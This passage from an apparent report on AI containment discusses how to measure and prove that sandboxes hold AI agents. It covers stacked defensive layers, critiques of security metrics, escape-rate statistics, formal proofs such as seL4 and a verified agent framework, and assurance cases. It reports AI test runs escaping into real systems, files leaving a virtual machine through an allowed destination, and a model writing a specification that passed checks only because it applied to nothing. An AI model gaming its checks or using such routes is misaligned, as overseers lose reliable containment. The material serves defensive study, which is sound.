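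If each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success, getting through takes 100 attempts on average. Two layers then take about 200 attempts and five take about 500, because the attacker keeps a working method for each layer while attacking the next. Since the effort only adds up, a stack of layers that are each easy to break is also easy to break. The difficulties would multiply if defenders noticed each failure at the second layer and repaired the hole in the first. The attacker would then have to get through the first layer about 100 times, which would take roughly 10,000 attempts. Difficulty does multiply in ciphers, where each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try, but it rarely does in ordinary software.

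The argument is sound for a patient attacker, but someone who gives up after ten attempts on each layer has about a 10% chance of passing one layer and a 1% chance of passing two, if the layers are independent. The value of a second layer therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and on whether the layers share a flaw. Januscape, the KVM flaw, bypassed the monitor altogether, so adding up the effort for each layer would have overstated the total by the monitor's share.

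### Numbers that few people had checked

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed much of the research from 1981 to 2008 that tried to express security in numbers. It classified this work by its view of security, what it tried to quantify, its assumptions and how researchers had validated the results. Verendel found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics, computer science and reliability theory, but had seldom compared the methods with one another or with data from working systems. Many of the assumptions also came from other fields and had little support in security.

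A NIST report on security metrics likewise noted how little had been published on metrics that had proved useful in practice. Researchers were still studying the problem six years after Verendel's survey, when Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes (2015) published *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods*.

Verendel's criticism applies to several measures used for isolation layers. The attack surface method, for example, had been tested against administrators' opinions and past patches, but not against attacks. Nguyen and Massacci's study of discovery curves is a partial exception. They tested predictions against later data, but the predictions were of vulnerability reports, not breaches.

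The survey concludes that quantified security remains unproven, not that it is impossible. Shostack (2010), in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that "security" is too broad to test. Similarly, no number correctly represents a person's health, but doctors can usefully measure many aspects of it. Shostack added that an incorrect measure can still help people improve a system. A reader who signed as Cormac was less hopeful and predicted that a repeat of the survey in 2019 would find many more papers but still no firm conclusion, because researchers rarely ask which experiment would prove them wrong.

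Flater argued, in slides for a NIST workshop on software metrics, that the difficulty is prediction rather than measurement. Five kilograms means five times a standard unit, but vulnerability has no unit, so it usually makes no sense to call one program five times as vulnerable as another. Measuring in expert hours or dollars avoids this objection because both have units. The problem of prediction remains, because the figure records what an earlier attacker spent, while an operator wants to know what the next one will need.

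### Claims that nobody can refute

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes the more basic objection that one breach proves a system is insecure, but no observation proves a system is secure, because security concerns the future. This makes it impossible to refute a claim that some measure is necessary. For example, refuting "untrusted agents are not secure unless they run in microVMs" would require finding an operator who is secure without microVMs. An operator who has run agents in containers for years without an escape does not qualify, since an escape could still happen. Similarly, Herley's six-character password at a large online retailer had lasted fifteen years without incident, but that does not prove it was secure.

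As a result, new attacks can add to the list of measures defenders must take, but no evidence can remove one. Herley adds that people often come to treat a measure that is sufficient against one attack as necessary, a mistake that no observation can expose.

The weaker claim that a defensive measure improves security has a similar problem. The claim is established if the measure's users suffer fewer breaches than other people, but its supporters can still defend it if there is no difference. They can say that the measure helps only when an attack occurs, just as lifeboats, in Herley's comparison, make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. They can also say that attackers may have found an easier target, or that the attack may be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference.

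Containment failures can be so rare that it is hard to measure whether a new boundary reduces them. In Anthropic's first review, about one test run in 23,500 broke into a real system. If a new boundary halved that rate, an operator would need about 1.1 million runs with the old boundary and as many with the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, assuming incidents are independent. Each set of runs would be nearly eight times the size of Anthropic's whole review.

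Defining security as whatever the metric counts avoids the problem but makes the claim circular. If "more secure" means "permits fewer system calls", a sandbox that permits 55 calls is by definition more secure than one that permits 84, whether or not it is harder to escape.

### Conditions and outcome data

As a partial remedy, Herley suggests stating the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. If the conditions hold and the difference does not appear, the claim that the measure works is false. For example, "a tighter filter improves security" becomes "this agent, with this budget, will escape less often once the operator has tightened the filter", which a tester can check by running the agent against both versions. Relative measures of security can be tested this way even if nobody can define an absolute one. The conditions must be precise because, as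 Herley points out, nobody can ever show that a condition such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" has been met.

Claims of sufficiency are easier to refute than claims about a rate. If a vendor states that a boundary stops a certain class of attack, one successful attack of that class proves the vendor wrong. If a vendor claims an escape rate of at most 0.3% per run, a tester should expect up to three escapes on average in 1,000 runs, and would need to see seven or more to reject the claim at the 5% level.

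Research on passwords has gone furthest in checking a security measure against data. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) traces the rule that passwords should contain capitals, digits and special characters to a 1978 recommendation. The rule was based on the assumption that it would lead people to choose random-looking strings. Hardly anybody checked this for three decades, partly because the same source also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made them hard to study. When researchers obtained data, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

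Researchers also tested the usual measure of password strength, an estimate of entropy, or randomness, and found that it correlated poorly with resistance to guessing. A study of anonymised data on 70 million Yahoo users then produced measures that worked better. This shows that researchers can test a security metric, reject it and replace it. These researchers had millions of passwords to examine and an attack that everyone agrees how to simulate, while people who study AI escapes have neither. They measured only resistance to guessing, though, and Herley and van Oorschot knew of no trial showing that people who follow password rules suffer less harm.

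Herley and van Oorschot reject the claim, made by some specialists, that security cannot meet ordinary scientific standards because attackers adapt. Biologists study pathogens that evolve, and astronomers cannot control the objects they observe, but neither group exempts its theories from testing.

### The stated requirements

Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for any claim based on a sandbox test, covering the sandbox, the assumptions, the means of intervening, the measurement procedure, the property the system showed, the scenarios the testers ran, and the remaining uncertainty. An invented escape claim in roughly this form might read: "In version 3 of this sandbox, with no network access and assuming that the host's logs record every escape, 1,000 runs of model M with 50 million tokens each produced no escapes, so the escape rate is below 0.3% per run with 95% confidence." A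 claim about deployment needs separate support for each assumption it adds.

Taken together, the critics and the designers of tests state six requirements:

- The claim names an attacker and a budget. Herley's objection to elastic conditions implies the first, and Abdelnabi and colleagues propose a fixed sum of money as the second.
- It describes the boundary and its configuration. Singh and colleagues require a record of the platform that ran the test, because a change in the platform can otherwise pass for an improvement in the system under test.
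- Other people can repeat the measurement. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) fixes the model, its sampling settings, the agent's configuration, the random seeds and the tools for every run, and saves a log of each action.
- There is evidence that the number predicts outcomes. Herley and van Oorschot insist that a model stands or falls by its predictions, however reasonable its assumptions look, and that a lack of data is no excuse.
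- The uncertainty is part of the result. Singh and colleagues include it in their standard form, and Abdelnabi and colleagues ask for the variance and the worst case as well as the average.
- Something triggers a new measurement. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* recommends rerunning tests automatically as models, prompts and policies change, and blocking a release if a chosen risk rate rises by more than, say, two percentage points. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to fuzzing competitions, which hold new rounds every few months.

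Five of these criteria are within a tester's control, but evidence that the metric predicts outcomes is not, because those outcomes are rare or unreported.

Repeatability can create false confidence, because a test that gives the same answer every time may be reproducing the same unrealistic condition. Singh and colleagues treat repeatability as separate from transfer, which is whether a result holds in the real deployment.

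### Proof in place of a number

A mathematical proof doesn't require estimating a rate. The best-known system software with such a proof is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel that keeps only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it was the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its C code of about 10,000 lines matches its specification.

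The specification sets out what the kernel may do in response to every request, and the proof shows that the code never does anything else. Writing past the end of a memory buffer, for example, is not permitted, so the proof rules out every error of that kind. The proof covers all inputs, including rare ones that a random fuzzer would almost never try. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program, the enforcement of access rights, and the flow of information between programs that the kernel is supposed to keep apart. A proof-checking program verified the steps.

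These proofs depend on assumptions. The proof about the C code assumed that the compiler translated the code correctly, an assumption that the later proof about the compiled program removed. The C proof also excluded hardware faults, as Moon and Varshney (2026) note in *Containment Verification*. Processor weaknesses such as transient execution threaten any proof whose processor model omits them. Kernel proofs also do not cover the services around the kernel. A verified kernel would not have stopped the files that left Anthropic's virtual machine through a permitted network destination.

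In *Guarantees in Security*, Böhme (2024) observes that even provable security does not stop attackers from finding flaws. Herley and van Oorschot give an example from SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Researchers attacked a variant that others had proved secure. The proof was valid, but its model ignored differences in how real programs report errors, and those differences leaked information. Herley and van Oorschot conclude that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable, because checking whether the system meets the proof's assumptions requires observation. They value a proof because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". An operator who trusts the proof therefore has fewer things left to check.

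### Proofs about AI containment

Most sandboxing for AI agents still relies on practical isolation, according to the survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025), though some researchers have begun to pursue formal guarantees. Moon and Varshney have gone furthest with agents that use language models, by verifying PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out the actions a model chooses.

Moon and Varshney's proof treats the AI model as a source of arbitrary actions, assuming only that each is one of the four types the framework accepts. It assumes nothing about the model's training, goals or skill. The policy permits the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney define two abstract machines, one for the policy and one for the framework. The machines start in matching states, and every step of the framework's machine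 has a matching step in the policy's machine, so if no sequence of actions can make the policy's machine break the rules, none can make the framework's machine break them.

The guarantee therefore holds for any attacker with any budget, which no test can establish. But Moon and Varshney have to assume that every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the verified interface. The proof doesn't cover flaws in the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox or the hardware. The interface also has to be narrow. If it lets the agent run any shell command, the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on the shell. Coding agents usually need to run such commands, so their operators still depend on an isolation layer that nobody has verified. Moon and Varshney recommend using both the verified interface and an isolation layer.

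AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. In one workflow, the standard template had no field for the kind of effect that mattered, and a model with access to the framework's code left the nearest field empty. This made the safety property true only because it applied to nothing. The result passed the proof checker and all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks. A reader who learns only that a machine has checked the proof can't tell whether the proven property was the intended one.

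*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) uses an automatic solver to look for certain classes of arithmetic error in the source code of sandbox infrastructure. Any error the solver reports is reachable within the mathematical description of the code, but the method will miss others, so a clean result is much weaker than seL4's proof.

The size of isolation software is another limit. libkrun and Firecracker have seven to nine times as many lines of code as the original seL4 proof covered, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories* describes the cost of proofs like seL4's as substantial. AI may reduce the labour. In September 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* described using AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching.

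### Assurance cases

An assurance case can combine a proof with other kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence and stated assumptions. An assurance case whose main claim concerns safety is called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases for AI. Some of the claims assert safety directly, and others only within stated constraints. The arguments include arguments from containment, comparisons and estimates of risk.

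Here is an invented case for the claim that an agent using a particular model will stay inside a particular sandbox:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The engine has every published security fix | version record, checked against advisories | one missing fix |
| The agent can reach only the approved network destinations | connection attempts from inside the sandbox | one connection elsewhere |
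| The approved destinations cannot carry files out | review and tests of each service | one file that arrives outside |
| The model escapes in fewer than 0.3% of runs at the stated budget | 1,000 runs without an escape | too many escapes in further runs |

The case shows a reviewer where support is missing, which a single score does not, and this makes it easier to apply Singh and colleagues' rule about the weakest evidence. Confidence in the whole case also falls as claims are added. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of these four claims can justify only 80% confidence in all four together, unless they know how the possible errors are related.

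A drawback of assurance cases is that they are hard to compare. Two vendors can each present a reasonable case with different claims, assumptions and evidence, and an operator cannot rank them without judging the arguments. The vendor also chooses what to include. Herley and van Oorschot's standard applies here too: evidence counts most when it comes from a serious attempt to prove the claim wrong. In the invented example, 1,000 runs by an agent instructed to escape would meet that standard, unlike 1,000 runs of ordinary office work.
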